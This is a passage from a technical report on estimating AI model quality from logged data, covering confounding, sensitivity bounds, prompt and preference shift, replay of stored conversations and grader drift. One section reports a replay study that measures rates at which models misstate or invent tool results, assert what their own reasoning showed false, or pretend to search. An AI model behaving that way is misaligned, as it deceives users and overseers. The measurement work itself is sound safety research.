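Real users do match models to tasks. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Anthropic, 2026) covers how people used Claude models in February 2026. Among paying users of Anthropic's website, Opus, the strongest class of model, handled 55% of computing and mathematical tasks but 45% of educational ones. Their share of conversations using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points for every extra $10 an hour that workers typically earn for a task. Among developers using Claude through its programming interface, the share rose by 2.8 points.

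Anthropic also found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 points higher than newer users, as judged by Claude itself. The gap remained about 4 points after adjusting for the task, the model, the country and other factors. If experienced users also choose Opus more often, their skill would raise its success rate in a raw comparison, while its harder tasks would lower that rate. The direction of the overall bias is therefore hard to guess.

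### Combining an experiment, replay and the log

Assigning models at random removes this bias, but small experiments give noisy results. A team would need about 570 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the 7.5-point gap between A and B at the usual 5% significance level. Overriding users' choices that often may annoy them, so teams want to learn more from fewer randomised tasks.

Jin and Syrgkanis combine three sources of data: a large confounded log, a small randomised experiment, and replay of each model on stored prompts. They prove that the experiment and replay together determine a model's value:

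V(a) = E( r(x,y) ), with x drawn from the prompt population and y from replaying model a on x

Here r(x,y) is the average grade that users in the experiment give output y for prompt x. Replay shows which outputs the model writes.

The log has many more grades, but using them to estimate r(x,y) can bias the estimate because they come from users who chose the model. Suppose half of all readers like short summaries and would give a particular one 0.9, and the other half would give it 0.5. Its average grade over all readers would be 0.7. If 80% of the readers who chose the model that wrote it like short summaries, its average in the log would be 0.82. Adjusting for the prompt and the summary does not remove this difference, because both are the same in the two averages.

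The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. *Chance assigns the models in the experiment.* This makes the users who see each output a fair sample of those who send that prompt.
2. *Replay is faithful, and the experiment covers its outputs.* The team must store everything that influenced the model, including retrieved documents and tool results. Any output that replay can produce must also have had a chance of appearing in the experiment.
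3. *Grading works the same way everywhere.* A given user must grade a given text by the same standard in the log, in the experiment and after release. The model may affect the grade only through its text, so a visible brand name or a slow response could violate the design.
4. *Users' hidden traits don't influence the output once the prompt and model are fixed.* This generally fails in multi-turn conversations.
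5. *The experiment's prompts represent the population of interest.*

The proof starts with assumptions 1 and 4, which make the experiment's average grade for a given prompt and output an average over the ordinary mix of users. By assumption 3, this average also applies after release. Under assumption 2, replay gives the right mix of outputs for each prompt, and assumption 5 gives the right mix of prompts. No step uses the log, so the result holds however badly the log is confounded.

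The theorem covers only models that took part in the experiment. With unlimited data, their average grades in the experiment would be enough to evaluate them. Replay helps when the experiment is small, because grades of A's outputs can also help score similar outputs from B. Replay should also work for a new model if the experiment has grades for outputs like the new model's, although the theorem does not state this.

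Two models rarely write identical text, so an analyst has to fit a predictor of r(x,y) for outputs nobody has graded. Using the log can make those predictions less noisy, but it may bring back some of the log's bias.

### How much did the log help?

Jin and Syrgkanis tested several ways of fitting the prediction model. One uses only the experiment, and another uses only the log. A third pools both and uses the experiment to set the log's weight.

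Their summarisation benchmark has 48 difficult news articles and 20 systems. A language model scored each summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four simulated types of user weighted these qualities differently. The researchers then generated artificial logs, in which user type could influence the choice of system, and artificial experiments, in which it could not. They measured regret, the average grade lost by using the system a method recommends for each article instead of the best one.

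| Method | Log 2,000, experiment 20 | Log 2,000, experiment 200 | Log 20,000, experiment 20 | Log 20,000, experiment 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Pooled | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |

Using the log reduced regret when there were 20 randomised grades, but with 200, the experiment alone did slightly better than either alternative. Adding 180 randomised grades lowered the experiment-only method's regret by 0.0049 with the smaller log and by 0.0022 with the larger one. Adding 18,000 log records lowered the pooled method's regret by only 0.0008.

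These differences are small compared with the noise. The experiment-only method ignores the log, so the log's size should not affect its results. But with 20 randomised grades, its regret was 0.0170 in one column and 0.0140 in another. That gap of 0.0030 is similar to the log's apparent benefit. The results average 30 runs, but each run tested the methods on only about ten articles.

The log-only method also did well despite the confounding, so the bias in these artificial logs cannot have changed many recommendations. The benchmark is therefore a weak test of cases where confounding reverses a ranking, as in the coding example.

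In a separate simulation with known true values, the researchers varied the strength of confounding across six levels. With 20,000 log records and 20 randomised grades, pooling had the lowest regret at all six. With 100 randomised grades, the experiment-only method had the lowest regret at every level except the one with no confounding.

They also estimated each summarisation system's overall value, with and without a doubly robust correction based on the experiment. The table shows the typical error with a log of 20,000:

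| Prediction model | Randomised grades | Direct method | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 100 | 0.048 | 0.046 |
| Log only | 800 | 0.048 | 0.031 |
| Pooled | 100 | 0.048 | 0.072 |
| Pooled | 800 | 0.048 | 0.033 |
| Experiment only | 100 | 0.109 | 0.250 |
| Experiment only | 800 | 0.060 | 0.080 |

With 100 grades spread over 20 systems, each system's correction depends on about five graded summaries. This made the correction so noisy that it more than doubled the error of the experiment-only method. The correction helped the log-only method because it reduced that method's bias. In a simulation with strong confounding and a deliberately crude prediction model, the correction reduced the error from 0.066 to 0.015 with 3,200 randomised grades.

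The coding benchmark used real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, with stored patches written by different coding agents. One method used the log only to learn a compact description of each patch, then fitted the randomised grades to that description. When the grade depended on patch quality, such as size and focus, this method's regret was 0.004 lower than the better of the log-only and pooled methods. When the grade gave full weight to whether the patch fixed the bug, its regret was 0.042 higher. The description explained 35% of the variation in grades in the first case but only 8% in the second, so the log's information about style was of little help in predicting correctness.

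Both benchmarks used real model outputs, but the logs and experiments were artificial. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend running a live randomised test to confirm any release decision.

### Sensitivity analysis

A team without an experiment can still use *sensitivity analysis* to find how strong the confounding would have to be to overturn its conclusion. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* that a log with hidden confounding cannot determine a single value for a policy. It can determine a range if the analyst assumes a limit on the confounding.

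A common way to set that limit is the *marginal sensitivity model*, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006. Ishikawa, He and Kanamori (2023), in *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference*, credit an algorithm from 2019 with reviving interest in it. Let u stand for the hidden factor, and recall that the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). The model assumes that

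1/Γ ≤ (odds of choosing A, given x and u) / (odds of choosing A, given x only) ≤ Γ

When Γ is 1, the hidden factor has no effect on the choice. When Γ is 2, it can at most double or halve the odds. In the coding example, the odds of choosing A are 1 overall, 4 for hard tasks and 1/4 for easy ones, so the true Γ is 4. The analyst doesn't know this because the log doesn't record difficulty.

To see how the range arises, suppose the analyst assumes that Γ is 1.5. A succeeded on 330 of its 500 tasks and failed on 170. The analyst wants to estimate how A would have done on the 500 tasks that went to B. If Γ were 1, each of A's tasks would stand for one of B's. With a Γ of 1.5, each can stand for between 0.67 and 1.5 of B's tasks, as long as the total is 500.

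In the worst case, each failure stands for 1.5 tasks, which gives 255 failures and 245 successes, so A's value is (330 + 245)/1,000 = 0.575. In the best case, each failure stands for 0.67 tasks, which gives about 113 failures and 387 successes, so A's value is 0.717.

| Assumed Γ | Chance that a task goes to A, given difficulty | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.660 | 0.780 |
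| 1.5 | 40–60% | 0.575–0.717 | 0.725–0.817 |
| 2 | 33–67% | 0.495–0.745 | 0.670–0.835 |
| 4 | 20–80% | 0.413–0.788 | 0.488–0.863 |
| No limit | 0–100% | 0.330–0.830 | 0.390–0.890 |

The ranges for A and B begin to overlap when Γ is about 1.55. Below that, the analyst would wrongly conclude that B is certainly better. At the true Γ of 4, each range contains the correct value, 0.75 for A and 0.675 for B, but the ranges are too wide to show which model is better.

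These ranges are *sharp*, meaning that no narrower range would be valid under the same assumption. Without the requirement that the total be 500, A's lower limit at a Γ of 1.5 would be 0.55 instead of 0.575.

The correct weight is less certain for choices that users rarely make. With a Γ of 1.5, a formula in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) puts the correct weight between 0.83 and 1.25 times the ordinary one when the propensity is 50%, and between about 0.67 and 1.5 times when the propensity is 1%.

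A cautious decision rule cannot make up for information missing from the log. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares two such rules. One chooses the policy with the best worst-case value. In every row of the table, it would choose B, even though A is better. The other switches from the current policy only if the worst-case improvement is positive. At a Γ of 2, it would keep whichever model the team already used.

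### Choosing a value for Γ

The width of the range depends on Γ, which the analyst chooses, so the result is open to objection. Instead of defending a single choice, the analyst can report the value of Γ at which the conclusion changes, here 1.55. Readers then have to judge whether a hidden factor could plausibly shift the odds by that much.

Analysts often inform that judgement by comparing the hidden factor with recorded ones, leaving out each recorded factor in turn to see how much the estimated odds change. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) applies this to data on right heart catheterisation, a procedure for monitoring critically ill patients. Most of the recorded factors shifted the odds by more than was needed to overturn the finding that the procedure reduces 30-day survival. The paper therefore concludes that the data do not establish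 the harm.

The comparison is less convincing when it favours the original finding. Suppose the coding log records prompt length, and leaving it out changes the odds by a factor of at most 1.3. An analyst might conclude that a hidden factor of 1.55 is unlikely, even though difficulty has a factor of 4. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) stresses that such benchmarks do not limit the actual hidden factor unless one assumes it resembles the recorded ones.

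In *Calibrated sensitivity models*, McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024) build the comparison into the model by expressing hidden confounding as a multiple of measured confounding. This makes the parameter easier to interpret and lets the analyst account for uncertainty in the measured confounding. But they acknowledge that researchers could choose the comparison factors to make a result look robust. Leaving out one factor at a time can also understate confounding when several factors carry similar information, because the remaining ones make up for the one left out.

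A randomised experiment provides firmer evidence. In *Hidden yet quantifiable*, De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest Γ at which the range from observational data is consistent with a trial's result. In the coding example, a large experiment would show A ahead by 7.5 points, which requires a Γ of at least 2. This bound is well below the true value of 4 because difficulty only partly determines whether a model succeeds.

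They tested the method on the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study of hormone therapy. Its observational data suggested that the therapy protected against heart disease and stroke, while its randomised trial suggested the opposite. For heart disease, the lower bound on Γ was 1.224, above the critical value of 1.164 needed to overturn the observational finding. Much of the confounding came from how long women had already been taking hormones. Among women who had not used them before, the bound fell to 1.009, below the critical value of 1.017. For stroke, the bound was still above the critical value (1.052 against 1.017), which suggested that other hidden factors remained.

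The method can misclassify a difference between the two study populations as confounding, and it does not detect biases that cancel on average. It also gives no limit on confounding for kinds of people who were not in the trial. For example, a team that randomised models only for its free users would still have to guess how strong the confounding is among paying users.

Some critics argue that the marginal sensitivity model is too pessimistic because a few extreme cases can determine Γ. If 1% of users always choose A, their odds are infinite and no finite Γ is correct, even though they can barely affect the average. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) instead limits how much the true and recorded propensities differ on average. This makes the range less dependent on outliers, but the analyst still has to choose the limit and cannot tell from the log whether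 it is right.

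## What if prompts, users or the logging system changed over time?

An estimate from a log describes the period it covers. By the time a team releases a new system, people may be sending different prompts or wanting something different from the same prompts. The team may also have updated the old system during logging. Analysts can correct for a new mix of prompts by reweighting, and for updates by using the propensities of the version that produced each response. If what users want has changed, the team needs new grades.

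### When the mix of prompts shifts

Suppose a log from the spring has 800 general questions and 200 coding tasks. From this log, we estimate that a new model gives good answers to 90% of general questions and 50% of coding tasks, while the current model gives good answers to 80% and 70%. On the spring's mix of prompts, the new model does better overall, with 82% good answers against 78%. By the autumn, coding tasks make up 60% of prompts. The new model's overall share of good answers is then 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%, and the current model's is 74%, so the ranking has reversed although neither model has changed.

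The analyst can correct for this with a weight for each prompt:

v(x) = share of prompt x in the new period / share of prompt x in the log

General questions get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and coding tasks a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The new model's reweighted value is (800 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 200 × 3 × 0.5)/1,000 = 0.66, which is correct. In an IPS estimate, the prompt weight multiplies the ordinary importance weight:

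V(π) in the new period ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ v(xᵢ) wᵢ gᵢ

The prompt weights alone reduce the effective sample size (ESS) from 1,000 to 500, and the importance weights usually reduce it further.

This correction requires a sample of new prompts, but no grades for them. When prompts are free text, an analyst can train a classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones, using equal numbers of each, and weight each logged prompt by the predicted odds that it is new. A logged prompt with a predicted 75% chance of being new gets a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3.

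Reweighting assumes that prompts of a given kind are as hard as they used to be. If the autumn's coding tasks are harder than the spring's, a weight based only on the label "coding" won't correct for the difference. Reweighting also can't account for prompts that the log doesn't represent. If 15% of the autumn's prompts come with a video, which the product didn't accept in the spring, the log can narrow the new model's value only to a range 0.15 wide. Jin and Syrgkanis's design has the same limit. When the experiment's prompts differ from the target population's, the experiment and replay still determine a model's average grade for each prompt they cover, but not its overall value.

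### When users want something different

In the original chatbot log, users approved 60% of short answers and 80% of long ones, which gave the new version a value of 0.78. Suppose users then started reading the answers on their phones and came to prefer short ones, approving 75% of short answers and 65% of long ones. The new version's value would then be 0.66, below the old version's 0.74. The estimate from the log would still be 0.78, with an average weight of 1.00 and an ESS of 123.

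If tastes changed after logging ended, no reweighting of the old grades can reveal it. The log would be the same whether or not they changed, so any calculation on it would give the same answer. An analyst can only report how much a change of a given size would matter. For example, if no kind of output has gained or lost more than 0.05 in average grade, the new version's value is between 0.73 and 0.83.

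The team can fix this by collecting grades from current users. With 200 new grades for short answers, the rise from 60% to 75% would be more than four standard errors. A change in the graders or the label definitions can also cause such a rise, so the team needs to know who gave the new grades and under which instructions.

An apparent change in users' taste can also be an unrecorded shift in their prompts. If the log had stored each user's device and included some phone users, the analyst could have given the phone users' records more weight.

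### When the team updated the logging policy

A team that changes its system on a fixed schedule can still use the whole log, provided that each record includes the propensity that applied when the system produced the output. Suppose a chatbot gave long answers 10% of the time for the first 500 records and 50% of the time for the next 500. Users approved 90% of long answers in the first half and 70% in the second, because the questions had become harder. The value of always giving long answers over the whole period is 0.80.

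The log has 50 long answers from the first half, 45 of them good, and 250 from the second half, 175 of them good. With the correct weights of 10 and 2, IPS gives (45 × 10 + 175 × 2)/1,000 = 0.80. An analyst who used the overall share of long answers, 30%, as the propensity for every record would get 220/0.3/1,000 = 0.73. Time is then a confounder, and the error can't be detected from the weights, as with task difficulty in the coding example.

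The problem is harder when earlier grades determine later propensities. Many recommendation systems learn as they run and give more traffic to whatever has scored well so far. Statisticians call the resulting data adaptively collected.

Plain averages of such data tend to be too low. Suppose a system tries a style of answer that is good half the time. If the first grade is bad, the system drops the style, and the style's recorded average stays at 0. If the first grade is good, the system uses the style 1,000 more times, and the average settles near 0.5. If this process is repeated many times, the mean of the recorded averages is about 0.25, half the true value. The direct method inherits this bias when its prediction model is trained on such data.

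IPS and the doubly robust estimator remain unbiased if every propensity is correct given the history up to that point and none is zero. But the system may have almost stopped giving the outputs that the target policy prefers, which makes the weights very large. Zhan, Hadad and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits*, call this drifting overlap. They simulated a learning system with five kinds of prompt and five possible outputs, each best for one kind. The target policy always gave the output that suited the most common kind, which made up 60% of prompts. Overlap improved for those prompts but worsened for the other 40%, which gave the doubly robust estimator high variance and frequent extreme errors. The direct method's estimates were far too low.

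Ordinary confidence intervals can also fail, because they assume that the estimate would follow a single bell curve over many repetitions. If two outputs are equally good, which one the logging system settles on may depend on early luck. The estimate is precise in runs where the system settles on the target policy's output and very noisy in runs where it settles on the alternative. Over many runs, the estimates then follow a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one.

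Averages over an adaptive log can also hide failures on rarely chosen actions. Qiao and colleagues tested a standard conformal prediction method in a setting where some actions had as little as a 0.1% chance of being chosen. The method's prediction ranges should contain 90% of logged outcomes, but for the action with the worst result, they contained only about 42% of the outcomes that action would have produced.

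### Giving less weight to the noisy periods

Zhan and colleagues reduce the variance by averaging the records unequally. They start with each record's doubly robust score,

Γₜ = ĝₜ(xₜ, π) + wₜ (gₜ − ĝₜ(xₜ, yₜ)),

where the prediction model ĝₜ has learned only from records before t. The usual doubly robust estimate is the plain average of these scores. The adaptive version is

Σₜ hₜ Γₜ / Σₜ hₜ

The weight hₜ depends on how noisy a score is likely to be. Its variance is roughly proportional to

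vₜ = E( Σ π(y|x)² / πₜ(y|x) ), summing over outputs y,

where πₜ is the logging policy at record t. A scheme called MinVar sets hₜ to 1/vₜ, which approximately minimises the variance of the estimate. Another, StableVar, sets hₜ to 1/√vₜ, which gives every term in the sum about the same variance.

For example, suppose the target policy always gives long answers, and the logging policy's chance of a long answer was 50% for 500 records and 1% for the next 500. Then vₜ is 2 in the first half and 100 in the second. If 80% of long answers are good and the prediction model is accurate, the standard errors are:

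| Averaging | Second half's share of the total weight | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0.090 |
| StableVar | 12% | 0.031 |
| MinVar | 2% | 0.025 |

StableVar is less precise than MinVar here, but Zhan and colleagues prove that it can give valid confidence intervals for large logs. Their proof requires that propensities shrink more slowly than 1/√t and that the system's long-run behaviour doesn't depend on chance results early on. They also propose using separate weights for each kind of prompt. These weights gave more accurate estimates in their simulations, but proving that the intervals are valid requires stricter conditions, and the intervals missed their nominal coverage when all outputs were equally good.

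On 86 public classification datasets turned into decision problems, both schemes had lower error than the doubly robust estimator in most cases, and half the error in many. MinVar was usually the more accurate.

All of these results assume that prompts and preferences stay fixed. In the example, MinVar puts 98% of its weight on the first half of the log. If users' tastes changed halfway through, the estimate would mostly reflect their earlier tastes but still have a small standard error.

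### Replaying a new model on stored conversations

A team can take a stored conversation, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have a new model write the next reply. This tests the new model's reply in situations that the old model helped create.

Suppose the old chatbot misunderstands 5% of opening requests and the new one misunderstands 20%. Either chatbot fails on the next turn 50% of the time after a misunderstanding and 5% of the time otherwise. Replaying the new chatbot on second turns stored from the old chatbot's conversations gives a failure rate of 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 7%. In live use, the rate would be 14%, because the new chatbot would misunderstand more opening requests.

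In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) compared such replays with what happened after release. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For each new model, they sampled conversations with its predecessor, regenerated one reply with the new model, and had a judge model check that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same judge to the new model's real conversations. They excluded business customers, API traffic and conversations with attached files.

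For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before release. It then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts after release, but before looking at the outcomes. The table shows five of the 20 categories, as rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
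| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicated was false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the live rates on a logarithmic scale, mostly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's live rates are used as the forecasts instead.

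Overall, replay did no better than assuming that nothing would change. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, and the preregistered test showed no advantage. Replay was more useful for detecting larger changes. It beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Across all the releases, it correctly predicted the direction of such changes 84% of the time. For the types of disallowed content where a comparison was possible, replay was right in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual test on deliberately difficult prompts was right in 7.

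The worst forecast, for the calculator behaviour, was too low by a factor of 21. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Any gap between those results and the live rates must come from the replay software or the judge, since the model and the mix of conversations are the same. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. Changing only the source of the conversations, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.2, changed each rate by at most a factor of about 2.5. Preliminary attempts to simulate several turns did not improve the forecasts much. The models came out within months of each other and served the same product, so a larger change in what a model can do might shift conversations more.

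Much older conversations gave worse forecasts. In the same study, forecasts from replaying models on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. Age may not explain the whole gap, because WildChat's volunteers also differ from ordinary ChatGPT users. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the errors were about 37 times larger for six categories related to tool use and multi-step tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

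OpenAI has since used replay in its safety reports. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warned of "significant biases" in some estimates. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gave estimates within a factor of 1.2 of the live rates in the median category. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the replay software had changed too much since it made them.

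For GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared one replay with another instead of with live rates, so that errors common to both would cancel. The GPT-5.4 figures suggest that this helps only sometimes. In replay, the harassment rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Reducing GPT-5.2's live rate of 56.0 by the same proportion predicts a live rate of 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the actual 63.4 than the raw forecast of 36.5. For sexual content, the same correction would have lowered the forecast from 92 to 81, further from the actual 110.

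Replaying agents is harder because their actions change files and other systems. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate tool results. When the model had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services, its simulated runs passed for real ones in 49.5% of head-to-head comparisons, up from 11.6% without that access. Another language model made the comparisons, and its inability to tell the runs apart does not show that failure rates in simulation match those in live use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence about the two models' relative safety, but it does not check either rate against live use.

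### Checking for change

*Backtesting* means making a forecast with data up to some past date and comparing it with what happened next. The simplest backtest uses a system that ran unchanged throughout. Suppose the old chatbot averaged 0.62 on 1,000 records in January and 0.55 on 1,000 in February, a gap of more than three standard errors. Weak overlap and wrong propensities can't explain the gap, because every importance weight is 1. A backtest of a new system should include the no-change forecast as a baseline, and the team should keep the software and graders fixed until it has the outcomes.

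An analyst can also divide the log into periods and compare the estimates, but this check is weak when overlap is poor. In the original chatbot log, the SNIPS estimate from each quarter of the records has a standard error of about 0.07, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 between two quarters could easily be chance. Comparing unweighted grades for one kind of output is often more sensitive. In the log with the updated policy, approval of long answers drops from 90% to 70%, a difference of nearly four standard errors.

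If reweighting the periods to the same mix of prompts removes the difference between them, the mix probably caused it. If the difference remains, users, graders or unmeasured details of the prompts may have changed. Williams and colleagues found that, in the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more between weeks of a single release than between consecutive releases. OpenAI had also adjusted its standing instructions during those weeks, so the variation didn't come only from users. Williams and colleagues had sampled conversations from long periods, and concluded that the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

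To test for a shift in prompts, an analyst trains a classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones and measures its accuracy on prompts it wasn't trained on. With equal numbers of each, an accuracy of 50% means it found no difference. In the spring and autumn example, guessing "autumn" for every coding task and "spring" for every general question would be right 70% of the time. The classifier may also detect differences that don't affect grades, such as the names of new products, so the analyst should check how far reweighting moves the estimate. A fall from 0.82 to 0.66 could change the decision, while a fall from 0.82 to 0.81 probably wouldn't.

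## What happens to the estimate when graders tire or drift?

The people who grade outputs can become stricter, more lenient or less careful as they work, even if the prompts, users and logging system stay the same. *Grader drift* is any change over time in how a grader scores the same kind of output, and fatigue is one cause. Only some of this drift cancels out when a team compares two systems.

### Which drift cancels out

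Let gᵢ be the grade that output i would have received without drift, and dᵢ the error that drift adds. The log contains gᵢ + dᵢ, so the IPS estimate is

IPS = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ

The first term is the estimate the analyst wants, and the second is the error. Suppose that d depends only on when a grader scored the output, and that this time is unrelated to the prompts and outputs. The time is then unrelated to the importance weights too. Correct weights average 1, so

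E(w × d) = E(w) × E(d) = E(d)

The result doesn't depend on the target policy. Every system's estimate shifts by the same amount, and the differences between systems stay correct.

If drift depends on the kind of output, the expected error is the average of d over the target policy's outputs, so two systems that write different things get different errors. The same problem arises if graders score outputs in an order related to their content, or score one system's outputs before the other's.

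The table applies this to the original chatbot log. Unless stated otherwise, the graders' approval rate falls steadily by 10 percentage points from the first answer they grade to the last.

| Grading | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Drift, answers in random order | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Drift, short answers first and long ones last | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
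| Random order, but approval falls only for long answers, from 80% to 60% | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Old version graded before the drift, fresh answers from the new version graded after it | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Sorting by length distorts the estimate because the long answers all fall in the last tenth of the queue. On average, graders' approval rate is 9.5 points too low for long answers and 4.5 points too low for short ones. In the last row, a drop of more than 16 points would make the better version look worse. The first four rows all use the same importance weights, so no check on the weights can distinguish them.

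The shift is the same for every system only on average over many possible logs. In any one log, graders may happen to see the heavily weighted answers earlier or later than the others. This would typically move the SNIPS estimate by about 0.003 with an effective sample size (ESS) of 123, and by about 0.017 with an ESS of three, as in the example of 200-token replies.

### Careless errors and heavily weighted records

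Tired graders may also simply make more mistakes. If a grader judges both good and bad answers correctly with probability a, a system with true value V receives an average grade of

a × V + (1 − a) × (1 − V)

The difference between two systems is therefore multiplied by 2a − 1.

| Graders' accuracy | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.620 | 0.780 | 0.160 |
| 95% | 0.608 | 0.752 | 0.144 |
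| 80% | 0.572 | 0.668 | 0.096 |

The ranking of the two systems stays the same as long as grader accuracy is above 50% and is the same for both. But grading errors shrink the measured difference between the systems, which makes it harder to detect. A live test with 80% accurate graders would need about two and a half times as many graded answers as one with 95% accurate graders.

The effect of a grading mistake on a weighted estimate depends on the record's weight. Changing one grade from good to bad lowers the IPS estimate by w/n, which is 0.009 for a long answer with a weight of 9 and about 0.0001 for a short answer with a weight of 1/9. The mistake on the long answer moves the estimate 81 times as far. A team that can check only some of the grades should therefore start with the records that have the largest weights. In this log, regrading the 100 long answers would cover 90% of the total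 weight.

### Evidence from university grading

The largest study of grading order, *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023), used records from Canvas, a system through which students submit coursework and teachers mark it. Its main sample contained about 10 million submissions that people graded at a large American public university between 2014 and 2022. The researchers expressed each score relative to the average for its assignment and adjusted for the grader and many student characteristics, including previous grades.

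Graders gave their 50th to 60th submissions scores 0.2 standard deviations lower than their first ten. On the chatbot's scale, that would be a fall of about 0.10, the same as the drift in the first table. Their written comments also became more negative and less polite, even after adjusting for the score.

Canvas sorts submissions by surname unless the grader changes the setting, so students whose surnames begin with A were marked 8th on average and those with Z 40th. Students with late surnames received lower scores. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, puts the loss for surnames from U to Z at about 0.6 points out of 100. Grading order seems to explain this better than weaker work by those students, because scores also fell along the queue when graders used an order nearly unrelated to surnames. When graders worked from Z to A, students with early surnames were at a disadvantage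 instead.

Lower scores don't prove that graders were tired, since the graders may have become better at spotting mistakes. Pei and colleagues argue that quality fell, because students whose work was marked later requested more regrades, even after an adjustment for their scores. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the study defines a submission's position by the last time its grade changed. If a student requests a regrade and the grader changes the mark, the submission moves to the end of the queue, which would link late positions to regrade requests even if graders never tired. The fall in scores is harder to explain this way, because successful requests usually raise a mark.

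### Evidence from annotation projects

The study that looks most like a case of fatigue is *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026). Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language, sorted 3,565 Setswana tweets into five categories, such as positive, negative and neutral. After a training round, they worked through seven batches over about ten weeks, each at their own pace and without seeing the others' labels.

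The study measures agreement with a version of kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected if people chose labels at random. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, this means two annotators agreed on about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end. Two graders marking answers as good or bad would also agree 68% of the time if each were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent.

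The annotators also began to repeat labels more often. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, most clearly for two of the three annotators. Speed didn't explain the disagreement. The annotators sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and they spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

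The strongest predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the three annotators had labelled the same tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

These results cannot isolate the effect of fatigue, because several things changed at once. In the first two batches, the annotators labelled the same tweet less than a day apart on average, but in the last batch the gap was over 20 days. The later batches also coincided with coursework deadlines and approaching exams, which Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest spread the work over more days. Tiredness, distraction and the time gap could each have lowered agreement.

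The 0.98 for tweets labelled within a minute is also hard to interpret. Three people who reached the same tweet within a minute 901 times must have been working in step, possibly in the same room, so conversation may have contributed to the figure. Disagreement also doesn't show which annotator's standard changed. The project had no tweets with known labels and did not show anyone the same tweet twice, so it could not compare an annotator's later judgements with the correct answer or with their own earlier ones.

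Even the longer runs have another possible explanation. If labels come in random order and label k makes up a share pₖ of the total, the average run length is about

1 / (1 − Σₖ pₖ²)

The final shares of positive, negative and neutral tweets were about 15%, 42% and 43%, so chance alone would produce an average run of 1.62 identical labels. In a batch with 10% positive, 35% negative and 55% neutral tweets, the average would be 1.77. Average runs of 1.7 to 1.9 could therefore come from a change in the mix of tweets or from inattention.

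An older and much larger study found almost no decline. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, followed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays workers for short online tasks. The tasks were describing parts of images, writing questions and answers about images, and checking other workers' questions and answers. The table shows the accuracy of workers who completed at least 100 tasks:

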